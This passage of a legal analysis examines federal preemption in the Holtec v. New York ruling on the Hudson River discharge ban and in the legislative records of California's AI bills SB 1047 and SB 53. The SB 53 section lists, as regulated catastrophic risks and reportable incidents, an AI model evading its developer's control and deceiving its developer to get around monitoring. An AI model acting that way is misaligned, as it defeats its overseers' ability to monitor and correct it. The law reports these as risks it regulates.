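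In *Holtec International v. The State of New York*, decided on 24 September 2025, Judge Kenneth Karas of the federal trial court in White Plains held that federal law preempted the ban (Karas, 2025). He followed the Vermont decision in looking beyond the law's stated purpose, and found for the state on that issue. He ruled against the state because of the law's effect on Holtec's decisions about radioactive water.

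### Two sets of reasons

State senator Peter Harckham introduced a first bill, S5181, in February 2023 that would have barred anyone from discharging radioactive material into any of the state's waters. In a supporting memorandum, he wrote that the Hudson supplied drinking water to more than 100,000 New Yorkers and that exposure was "not only a possible health risk, but also a serious economic risk". He also called existing regulations a minimum that had to become more protective. That comes close to replacing the NRC's judgment of radiation safety with the state's own, which *Pacific Gas* forbids.

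In May, Harckham and Assembly Member Dana Levenberg introduced two identical bills that covered only the Hudson and only the decommissioning of nuclear plants. Their memoranda no longer gave health as a reason. Harckham wrote about jobs, property values and development in the Hudson Valley, and Levenberg gave the purpose as protecting riverside communities from "adverse economic impacts". Both sponsors listed their bills as "new" under prior legislative history. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the legislation on 18 August 2023. WAMC's *New York challenges federal ruling allowing wastewater dumping at Indian Point* (2025) calls it the "Save the Hudson Act".

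The legislature declared in the law's findings that discharges harmed the local economy and that a closed plant no longer brought the benefits that had once offset this harm. This gives an economic reason for banning discharges only during decommissioning. A legislature worried only about radiation would have little reason to treat water from closed and running plants differently. But Indian Point had no running reactor by 2023, so the supporters gave up nothing by accepting that limit.

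The ban applied only "to the extent not subject to preemption by federal law". New York's legislators thus addressed in the statute itself the risk of preemption that Vermont's had discussed in committee. Karas did not use the phrase in his reasoning, and it could hardly have saved the ban, because Holtec would still be free to discharge if federal law preempted the ban.

### Why the state won on purpose

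Holtec sued in April 2024, and both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. Karas adopted a two-part test from *Williams v. BHI Energy*, a 2023 federal trial court decision from Minnesota. Under the first part, if a state regulates an activity that section 2021(c) of the Atomic Energy Act reserves to the NRC, the court asks whether the state's purpose was nuclear safety. Under the second part, the court applies the "direct and substantial effect" test from *English v. General Electric*, whatever the law's purpose.

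The reserved activities include disposal into the "ocean or sea", but Karas did not read those words to cover a tidal river. They also include the disposal of nuclear material that the NRC allows only under licence. New York argued that this category did not apply because the expected radiation exposure was only about a thousandth of the 25-millirem safety limit. Karas rejected this argument because the category depends on whether disposal needs a licence, not on whether it would exceed a limit. The ban therefore covered a reserved activity, so he could examine the ban's purpose.

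The judge took that rule from *Virginia Uranium* (2019), reading the lead opinion and Justice Ginsburg's concurrence as agreeing that courts may examine a state's purpose when it regulates an activity reserved to the federal government. He saw "some tension" at first glance between that case and *Entergy v. Shumlin*, but he did not treat *Entergy* as overruled, and he quoted it when he rejected New York's argument that courts should look only at the purpose stated in the statute. He also took from Justice Gorsuch a warning against "piling inference upon inference" about what legislators secretly wanted.

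Karas showed the same caution in ranking the evidence, putting committee reports first, then floor statements by sponsors, then those of other members. He quoted a 2017 Supreme Court opinion that called excerpts from committee hearings and scattered floor remarks "among the least illuminating forms of legislative history". New York had no committee report, so he relied mainly on what Harckham and Levenberg said in the floor debates. Much of Entergy's evidence against Vermont came from committee rooms, so it would fall near the bottom of this ranking. Karas did not make that comparison, but a state defending a law against similar recordings could.

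Holtec also offered transcripts of two public hearings that a state board overseeing the decommissioning held in April 2023. Karas gave the transcripts little weight, and found that the sponsors' comments at the hearings matched what they later said on the floor.

The judge refused to use the first bill, S5181, as evidence, declining to follow Holtec "down the inferential rabbit hole". Part of his explanation is weak, since he quoted warnings about *subsequent* legislative history and S5181 came before the law. He also cited *Pacific Gas*, which supports him better, because the Supreme Court there refused to count a failed ballot initiative against California's moratorium. Still, S5181 was only three months older than the law and came from one of its sponsors. The second version no longer covered other rivers or other dischargers, but it still barred Holtec from putting its water in the Hudson.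 A judge more willing to draw inferences could have concluded that the sponsors had kept the rule for Holtec and changed their reasons for it.

In the Senate, Harckham conceded that the federal government "does have preemption" over health impacts and said the bill relied on *Pacific Gas* and the savings clause in section 2021(k). He said repeatedly that the bill was about economic harm, not health or radiation levels, and Levenberg gave the Assembly the same explanation. Holtec answered that every economic reason the sponsors gave depended on fear of radiation, and the sponsors had largely admitted this. Harckham described panic in the community at the news that 1.5 million gallons of tritiated water were coming. Levenberg tied public perception to what people believed could happen to them if they swam or boated in the river.

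Karas did not think these admissions "poison[ed] their motivations". He wrote that New York's legislature had tried "to thread a needle it believed was created by *Pacific Gas*", whereas Vermont's had hidden a safety concern behind other reasons. He called the question a "close call" but could not find "an impermissible primary purpose", the standard the Second Circuit set in the Vermont case.

A fall in house prices is a real loss even if the fear that causes it is baseless, so a legislator who thought the water harmless could still want to prevent it. But people fear most things that involve radiation, so if their fear counts as an economic reason, a state could defend almost any radiation rule that way. California's reason in *Pacific Gas* did not have this problem, because a shortage of storage space would have raised costs even if nobody had feared the waste. Karas did not discuss that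 difference. He also did not ask whether New York's law would do much for its stated economic aims, a question the Second Circuit had asked about Vermont's law before it turned to the recordings.

His distinction between threading a needle and masking is also less clear than it sounds. Vermont's legislators also took legal advice and tried to stay within what *Pacific Gas* permits. The Second Circuit treated their attempts to hide their safety concerns as evidence of a safety purpose, but it never required concealment for preemption. New York's sponsors could learn from that ruling, issued ten years earlier, and they consistently gave one permitted reason in public. They may have been sincere, but a well-prepared legislature that masked its concerns, as Judge Carney had feared, would leave much the same record.

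### Why the effect was enough

The finding about the law's purpose did not save it, because Karas still had to apply the test from *English*. The state had forbidden a disposal method that federal rules allowed Holtec to use. Harckham had discussed alternatives, including mixing the water with clay and taking it away by truck or train, storing it in vented tanks, and letting it evaporate. Holtec would have to investigate the alternatives, choose one, make sure it met NRC rules, and carry it out. Karas held that this was a direct and substantial effect on decisions about radiological safety.

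New York objected that Holtec had not shown that any alternative was unsafe, or that the ban would affect nuclear safety at all. Karas answered that the test in *English* concerns effects on *decisions* about safety levels, so a challenger need not prove that anyone would receive more radiation. The state also claimed that all the alternatives were safe, but Karas pointed out that its evidence, a table of radiation doses from the plant's releases in 2023, could not show whether trucking the water away was safe.

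Karas cited a wide range of earlier cases. In one, a glider pilot could not sue a nuclear company over an arrest that followed the company's report to the police. In another, federal law displaced a state disability claim by a plant worker whose employer suspected alcohol abuse. Karas also cited the Federal Circuit's 2012 ruling on Vermont Yankee. The judges in that case reasoned that Vermont's demand for payments into its clean energy fund could deter a company from building dry storage and so affect safety decisions. The payments set no safety standard, and the fund survived Entergy's own suit against Vermont.

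Read this broadly, the word "substantial" excludes very little, because almost any state restriction on disposal forces a plant owner to consider another method. New York could fairly argue that a choice among methods with tiny doses is not a substantial matter of safety. The Supreme Court allowed the employee's claim in *English*, even though the threat of such claims may influence how a company handles safety complaints. The Hudson ban is a stronger case for preemption than that claim because it directly forbids a licensee to put radioactive water in a particular place.

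Vermont's Act 160 moved a decision to the legislature but, unlike the Hudson ban, set no rules for handling radioactive material. Entergy therefore needed the recordings to show why legislators wanted that power. The Vermont provisions closest to the Hudson ban are the cask requirements in the 2005 memorandum.

Entergy might also have argued from effect. Karas cites a Ninth Circuit ruling against a Washington state law on radioactive waste. The judges thought that a law designed to close a site for a long period would affect federal decisions about sending waste there. But the federal government ran that site, and applying the same reasoning to a private reactor would largely eliminate the power that *Pacific Gas* leaves to the states.

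Purpose and effect are separate grounds, so a challenger who proves the effect does not have to prove the purpose. Karas could have relied on the effect alone and never read the debates. He would have reached the same result if the sponsors had said nothing, if they had cared only about house prices, or if Harckham had openly called tritium a danger to health. He needed only the words of the ban and Holtec's disposal plans, so he could decide the case without a trial, unlike Judge Murtha in Vermont.

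Karas considered himself bound by *English*, in which the Supreme Court wrote that a law's purpose defines one part of the preempted field and its actual effect another. He noted that neither Gorsuch's nor Ginsburg's 2019 opinion had overruled it. New York has a reasonable textual objection, since Karas had just declined to find that safety was the ban's main purpose. If purpose decides whether a state keeps its power under section 2021(k), it is odd for the state to lose that power because of an effect.

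### The appeal

In October 2025, New York asked the Second Circuit to overturn the ruling (Goldberg, 2025, *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*). By late January 2026, the state had argued to the appeals court that federal law does not preempt the ban, according to the chronology in Law360's *Holtec International et al v. The State Of New York*. On 23 June, Engineering News-Record's *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict* reported that the judges would soon hear oral argument. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

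The outcome affects whether Holtec can discharge more than a million gallons of water into the Hudson. Jonathan Stempel reported for Reuters that Holtec has said the ban could delay the decommissioning until 2041. After the ruling, the environmental group Riverkeeper wrote in *Indian Point update federal court affirms overturning of Save the Hudson Act* that Holtec must give 30 days' notice before any discharge. Engineering News-Record reported that the U.S. energy secretary, Chris Wright, called in March 2026 for Holtec to reverse the decommissioning and refit Indian Point so it could reopen. The ban covers only discharges connected with decommissioning, so it might not apply to a plant returning to service.

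Averbach (2026), in *Why Nuclear Licensees Must Watch 2nd Circ.'s Holtec Review*, describes the question on appeal as whether the Atomic Energy Act preempts the ban even for disposal that follows an NRC licence. The judges could answer that without discussing the sponsors' statements. If they agree with Karas about the ban's effect, they can uphold his ruling on that ground alone and leave the Vermont decision unchanged.

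If they disagree about the effect, the debates become important again, because Holtec could still defend its victory by arguing that the law had a safety purpose. It could also argue that the law conflicts with federal law, an issue Karas did not decide. To rule on purpose, the court would have to decide whether economic harm caused by fear of radiation counts as a reason other than safety, and whether the Vermont decision applies when legislators have hidden nothing. It might also have to decide how much weight committee hearings deserve after *Virginia Uranium*. A three-judge panel could narrow the Vermont precedent on these points, but overruling it would normally take the full Second Circuit or the Supreme Court.

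## California's SB 1047: the record of a vetoed safety bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Because the bill never became law, no court can strike it down. Its record matters only as possible evidence about a later law, SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills, SB 53 a year after SB 1047.

### What the bill required

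The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied mainly to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm". The bill would have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm.

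Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers would have needed a yearly audit by an outside firm from 2026, and would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours to the state attorney general, who could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations.

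A judge could have found a safety purpose in the text of SB 1047, without any recordings of legislators. Its title contained the words "Safe and Secure", and its findings included a warning of "novel threats to public safety and security", whereas Vermont's Act 160 never mentioned radiation. Like New York's discharge ban, SB 1047 also had a clause under which it did not apply where federal law preempted it.

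### What a California record contains

In California, committee staff publish an analysis of a bill before the committee hears it. The analysis explains the bill, quotes its author and sets out the arguments on both sides. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) is 38 pages long, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) is 36. Staff write shorter floor analyses before the full Senate or Assembly votes. Under Proposition 54, which voters approved in 2016, the legislature must also record its public meetings on video and post the recordings online.

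California's hearings are much easier to search than Vermont's untranscribed tapes, because the news organisation CalMatters publishes transcripts that name the speakers. These transcripts are unofficial and contain errors. In one, Wiener rejects a "private rate of action", meaning a private right of action, which would have let individuals sue. A careful litigant would therefore check the transcripts against the video. Judge Murtha likewise treated the audio as the real evidence in the Vermont case.

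In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that promotes it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. But when federal judges give extra weight to a sponsor's floor statements, as Judge Karas did in New York, they mean the legislator who introduced the bill, who for SB 1047 was Wiener.

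### The state's rules on legislative history

In *Kaufman & Broad Communities v. Performance Plastering* (2005), a California appeals court listed the documents that the state's judges accept as legislative history, including committee analyses, floor statements, transcripts of committee hearings, earlier versions of a bill and predecessor bills. The court excluded an author's press releases and letters to individual legislators unless the whole legislature had received them. In a 1981 case about a teachers' union, the California Supreme Court had held that judges should generally disregard what one legislator, even the author, meant by a bill. They may consider the legislator's account of the discussions that led to the law, but not a personal opinion.

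These rules would exclude *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from the senator's office that described the bill as protecting society from AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and automated crime. Excluding it would hardly matter, since the bill's own definitions cover the same dangers.

The caution about bill authors' statements is sensible, because a court that relied on Wiener's summary of SB 1047 would have misunderstood the bill. At a hearing on 18 June 2024, Wiener told the Assembly privacy committee that the attorney general could sue "only if a catastrophic harm has happened" and the developer had not done a safety evaluation. According to the committee's analysis for the same hearing, the remedies were also available for an imminent threat to public safety.

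A federal court need not follow California's rules in a preemption case. It would normally accept the state courts' reading of what a California statute requires, but federal law governs whether the statute is preempted and what kind of evidence can prove a forbidden purpose. The Second Circuit quoted witnesses and officials who had no vote in Vermont's legislature. A federal judge could also be stricter than California's courts and give committee testimony little weight, as Karas suggested.

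### Safety as the stated aim

The five kinds of statement in the Vermont record are also useful for sorting this one, but the proportions are very different, and concern about safety dominates. In the Senate analysis of 2 April 2024, Wiener said developers of the most powerful models "must take basic precautions against serious risks to public safety and national security". The committee's staff wrote that the bill was meant to avoid "the more catastrophic possibilities" that experts had raised. The Center for AI Safety supported the bill by quoting its 2023 open letter, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, asked for "legislation with real teeth". The 16 April version of the bill lists Senators Roth and Stern as co-authors, but Wiener presented it at the Assembly hearings.

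In June, the Assembly committee's staff said the bill aimed to "mitigate the risk of catastrophic harms from AI models". At the 18 June hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that Wiener's goal was to prevent such harms and that she hoped everyone shared it (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). Ari Kagan, speaking for Economic Security California Action, argued against waiting for "an AI Chernobyl or Three Mile Island". The comparison has no legal significance, but it shows how directly the bill's supporters talked about disasters.

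Opponents also argued about safety. In the Senate analysis, Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed the dangers as "speculative fiction about imagined threats". CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), which covers a 2 July hearing, records Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, predicting that the bill would produce "a more dangerous, rather than a safer world" by pushing developers towards Chinese open-source models. Opponents' remarks are poor evidence of why other people voted for a bill, but these show that both sides agreed the bill was about safety.

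### Preemption, wording and distrust

Legislators did discuss preemption at the June hearing. Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin asked whether Congress was working on anything similar. Wiener replied that if Congress passed a reasonable law and chose to "occupy the field, that's a decision that they can make", and added that "preemption sometimes happens". He said he had taken the same position in 2018, when he wrote California's net neutrality law, and that a uniform federal law would be ideal. Later he said, "if Congress acts and preempts us, then that's that."

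Vermont's legislators were asking how to legislate near a field that Congress had already reserved. Wiener was talking about a law that Congress might pass, and he was willing to give way to it. His remarks show that he knew what field preemption was, but they do not suggest that he thought any existing federal law prohibited his bill.

Opponents preferred federal action but did not argue at the June hearing that a federal statute already displaced the bill. In April, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, wrote that AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level". A coalition of industry groups warned the Senate committee about a patchwork of state rules, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes technical guidance. When Bauer-Kahan asked in June which federal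 measures were enforceable, CalChamber's witness did not name any and said the state should wait to see what emerged. The opponents gave California reasons to hold back but did not show that it lacked the power to act.

Neither committee analysis contains advice to avoid the word "safety" or to disguise the bill's purpose, and nobody gave such advice at the June hearing. The largest of many wording changes replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" throughout. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill had switched between the two terms and defined one by reference to the other. The change did not conceal the bill's purpose, because the amended bill still listed weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime.

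That analysis records Wiener's commitment to keep adjusting the bill's terminology "without affecting the overall impact of the bill". In Vermont, a remark like that could have suggested that legislators were hiding a safety rule behind new words. For SB 1047, the stated reason was to clarify the bill and match the industry's standard terms, and the text still said openly that it was about safety.

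The SB 1047 record contains almost no distrust of a federal regulator, partly because no federal agency licensed AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. Wiener complained that Congress had passed no significant technology law since the 1990s except the TikTok ban, and Joe Patterson, the committee's vice chair, doubted that the federal government would "ever" get around to the subject. Both were complaining about inaction, whereas Vermont's witnesses distrusted the NRC's judgment. Wiener said he had modelled parts of the bill on Biden's order, and under the final text developers had to consider guidance from NIST and the federal AI Safety Institute.

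The distrust in this record is directed at the companies. Several had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to test their models for severe risks. Wiener answered that nobody knew who would be running the companies in five years or what pressure they would face to make a profit.

### Innovation and competition

At the June hearing, Wiener called the bill's purpose "twofold" and put competition and innovation first. Some provisions supported that description. The version before the committee would have required large developers and cloud companies to publish their prices and barred them from discriminating unlawfully among customers. It also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. Economic Security California Action had argued in April that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that smaller firms needed.

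These aims were probably sincere, since CalCompute would do little to help anyone disguise a safety law. But they became a smaller part of the bill. The final text has no pricing rules, and CalCompute would have started only if the legislature later funded it. Most of what remained concerned dangerous models. If a court had looked for SB 1047's primary purpose, as the Second Circuit did for Act 160, it would almost certainly have concluded that the purpose was safety.

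### Newsom's veto message

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that the state needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. His main objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public false confidence. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for important decisions.

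Governor Newsom rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He thought a California-only approach might be justified, particularly if Congress did not act, but wanted it to be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

Newsom's veto message is good evidence of why SB 1047 failed, but weaker evidence of what legislators wanted, because he was rejecting their work. It would have some bearing on a later bill written to meet his objections. It suggests that the dispute was about which safety rules to adopt, and Newsom did not use it to ask Wiener for a new bill with an economic purpose.

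### Whether the record can be used against a later bill

A company challenging SB 53 could argue that Wiener's aims are unlikely to have changed much in a year. His statements about SB 1047 came before SB 53, whereas the 2010 debate on Vermont's S.289 came after Act 160. California courts accept predecessor bills as legislative history. A judge who ignored his statements would also make it easy for a legislator to speak frankly about one bill, see it fail, and then give legally safer reasons for the next.

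California could reply that in *Pacific Gas* the failed Proposition 15 did not count against the moratorium. But SB 1047's record is stronger evidence of what legislators wanted, because both houses of the legislature passed the bill, whereas voters rejected Proposition 15. Judge Karas's refusal to consider S5181, an earlier bill by a sponsor of the Hudson River ban, is a closer parallel, though his decision binds no other court.

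The legislature also changed between the two bills, when Californians elected the whole Assembly and half the Senate in November 2024. Many statements about SB 1047 defended particular provisions, such as the shutdown requirement, so they are little help in explaining a later bill that leaves those provisions out.

A court can reasonably compare the texts of SB 1047 and SB 53 to work out what SB 53 means, because an omission may show that legislators decided against a requirement. Using Wiener's statements about SB 1047 to prove why the legislature passed SB 53 takes more inference. A judge would have to assume that Wiener's aim stayed the same, that the other legislators shared it, and that the veto did not change it. The SB 1047 record could support a conclusion that a court had already reached from SB 53's own text and hearings, which is how the Second Circuit used S.289. A challenger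 would need the older record most if SB 53's record contained only economic reasons, as New York's later record did, and in that situation Karas declined to look back.

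## California's SB 53: safety in the text and in the hearings

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. A challenger could cite the safety language in the new law's findings and definitions to show that California's legislators had safety in mind, and would hardly need the older bill.

### What the law requires

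The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same computing threshold that SB 1047 used. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

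Most of those duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a company's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
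- carrying out a cyberattack, or the equivalent of murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them, how it protects its models from theft, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model. The law sets no standard for these practices, so a company can write an undemanding framework. But the company must comply with the framework it publishes, which makes SB 53 more than a disclosure law. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model with certain dangerous abilities and then releases one, the state can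 seek a penalty.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company.

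All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model. They also include cases outside a test where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

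The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess or manage such incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Another part of the law sets up a consortium, if the legislature funds it, to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 1047 had also proposed.

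The attorney general can enforce the publishing and reporting rules only against large frontier developers, seeking up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves.

### From whistleblowers to transparency

Senator Wiener introduced a much smaller bill in February 2025 that contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, he said at the time that he was "closely monitoring" a working group of experts that Newsom had convened after the veto.

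The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 8 April, shows that even this version was largely about safety. The bill's whistleblower section already covered mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control. The staff called whistleblowers a "last line of defense" when companies put profit or growth ahead of the public. The bill's outside sponsors, Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, wrote that AI researchers would probably be the first to know if a product posed "a significant risk to public safety".

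According to a transcript from CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025), the committee had received no timely opposition to the bill and placed it on its consent calendar. Committees normally pass bills on that calendar together and without debate. The full Senate then approved SB 53 37 to 0. The bill did not yet contain safety frameworks or incident reports, so that vote provides little evidence of why senators wanted them.

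The working group published its final report in June. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. They recommended that developers disclose their risks and safety practices, that the state collect incident reports, and that outsiders evaluate models independently. They compared AI companies' knowledge of their own models with the tobacco industry's concealed knowledge that smoking causes cancer.

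Wiener amended the bill in July to add the transparency duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, printed a new statement in which he cited the report's "growing evidence" of severe harm from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. In one of the clearest statements of purpose a judge would find in the committee papers, the committee's staff wrote that the bill's core objectives were "to ensure the safe development and deployment of foundation models" and to do so in a responsible and verifiable way.

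Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would have to publish and follow them. Her committee strengthened the bill by adding yearly outside audits from 2030 and a duty to disclose whether a developer could shut its model down, but it did not require developers to have that ability.

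### The September amendments

By early September the bill was losing some of its stricter provisions. The 2 September version still required operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis. The final law does not require this. Bauer-Kahan explained in an 11 September hearing, transcribed by CalMatters, that the 5 September amendments were so extensive that the bill had to return to her committee.

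For that hearing, the staff prepared a second analysis, also titled Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which listed a dozen ways in which the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". The bill no longer required audits, and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold for large developers had risen from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors had lost whistleblower protection, and the attorney general could no longer change by regulation which companies the law covered.

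One item on the list resembles the editing in Vermont. The July bill required a "safety and security protocol", which the amended bill renamed a "frontier AI framework". Both terms were defined as technical and organisational protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The staff presented the new name as part of a change that also simplified what developers had to disclose and exempted smaller ones. They gave no legal reason for dropping the word "safety", and the same bill kept it in "critical safety incident". Vermont's officials and lawyers had advised describing a bill's aims in other words, but neither this analysis nor the Senate committee's in April contains such advice.

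Anthropic, an AI company the law would cover, supported the bill. It told the committee that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading companies already did, and would remove an incentive to cut back on safety to compete. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. CalChamber and two technology trade associations wanted further amendments. They argued that by concentrating on large developers, the bill neglected the "very real risks posed by small but malicious models". This was a safety argument, although it may also have served their larger members' interests. They also objected to a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error", to quarterly reports on internal use, and to separate whistleblower rules for one industry.

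The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. The Assembly then passed it 59 to 7, and the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Senators therefore eventually voted on the transparency duties, but with less agreement than in their first vote on the bill.

### Why disclosure replaced stricter rules

SB 53 covers many of the same dangers as SB 1047 but asks much less of developers.

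| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No general prohibition |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, or 30 per cent for later violations, if harm or an imminent threat resulted | $1 million per violation |

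The most important of several reasons in the record for the change was the veto, which led Newsom to commission the working group. Staff wrote in both Assembly analyses that SB 53 was meant to implement the group's recommendations. They called the bill's approach "light-touch" and described "transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". Anthropic praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

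The veto and the report do not fully explain SB 53, though. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, yet SB 53 kept the computing threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. CalChamber pointed out that the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The committee said it added a revenue test in July to spare smaller start-ups the burden.

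The working group had also favoured independent evaluation. In July the committee's staff wrote that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification", and they delayed the audits until 2030 because few qualified auditors existed. Two months later the bill no longer required audits, and the only reason the staff gave was opposition to the bill. Industry pressure therefore explains that cut better than expert advice does. The concessions may also have helped outside the legislature. Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

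Nobody quoted in the April or September analysis said that California had chosen disclosure to avoid federal preemption, and Newsom did not give that reason when he signed the law. Legislators may have discussed this motive privately. But the veto, the working group's advice and the opponents' objections are enough to explain the change.

### Congress and the federal government

In his April statement, Wiener made the sharpest criticism of the federal government in the record. He wrote that California's leadership mattered more than ever because the new administration was "shredding the guardrails meant to keep Americans safe" from the risks of advanced AI. He did not repeat the line in his July or September statements. The criticism went further than his complaints about Congress's inaction during the debate on SB 1047. It resembles the distrust of the NRC in Vermont's hearings because Wiener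 was objecting to federal officials' decisions about safety, but California had no federal licensing decision to overrule.

Others wrote about a gap in federal law. The Senate committee's staff referred to a "regulatory vacuum". Anthropic wrote that AI safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level" but that progress in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Some technology companies opposed the bill because they wanted federal legislation instead, according to VINnews' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025).

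In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) justified signing the bill by telling the Senate that California could offer a model for other governments "in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework". He said the law would let the state act quickly "to protect public safety, cybersecurity, and national security". If Congress or the federal government adopted standards at least as protective, he wanted the legislature to align state law with them while keeping "the high bar established by SB 53". Neither he nor the Assembly committee's staff, in September, mentioned Congress's failed attempt earlier that year to impose a moratorium on state AI laws.

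The text of SB 53 shows that legislators were aware of preemption. The law does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", a clause much like those in SB 1047 and New York's Hudson River ban. It also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a court strikes down one provision, a severability clause keeps the others in force as long as they can work without it.

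The incident-reporting rules accommodate federal law more specifically. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead, but it violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. Companies could thus avoid reporting under two sets of rules, and the state would keep its power to penalise them. The option does not extend to safety frameworks or transparency reports.

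These clauses show that the drafters expected federal rules on the same subject, perhaps soon. They do not suggest that anyone thought existing federal law prohibited the bill.

### Innovation, trust and workers

Some of SB 53's other stated aims have little to do with catastrophe. The findings begin with California's lead in AI research and the benefits AI could bring to medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science. They also include the aim of avoiding burdens on smaller companies. Wiener ended his statements in April, July and September by saying the bill would show "that safety does not stifle success".

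CalCompute is the best evidence of an aim separate from safety. The Senate committee's staff supported it by citing the gap in computing power between technology companies and universities. Meta planned to buy 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. Giving researchers and start-ups more computing power would be worthwhile even if frontier models posed no danger. But CalCompute does nothing until the legislature funds it, and its mandate includes AI that is "safe" as well as ethical, equitable and sustainable.

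Public information is harder to separate from safety. According to the findings, greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". A customer might reasonably want to know a model's intended uses and restrictions, which every frontier developer must publish. But the longer reports that large developers must publish are about catastrophic risk, and so are the summaries they send to the state.

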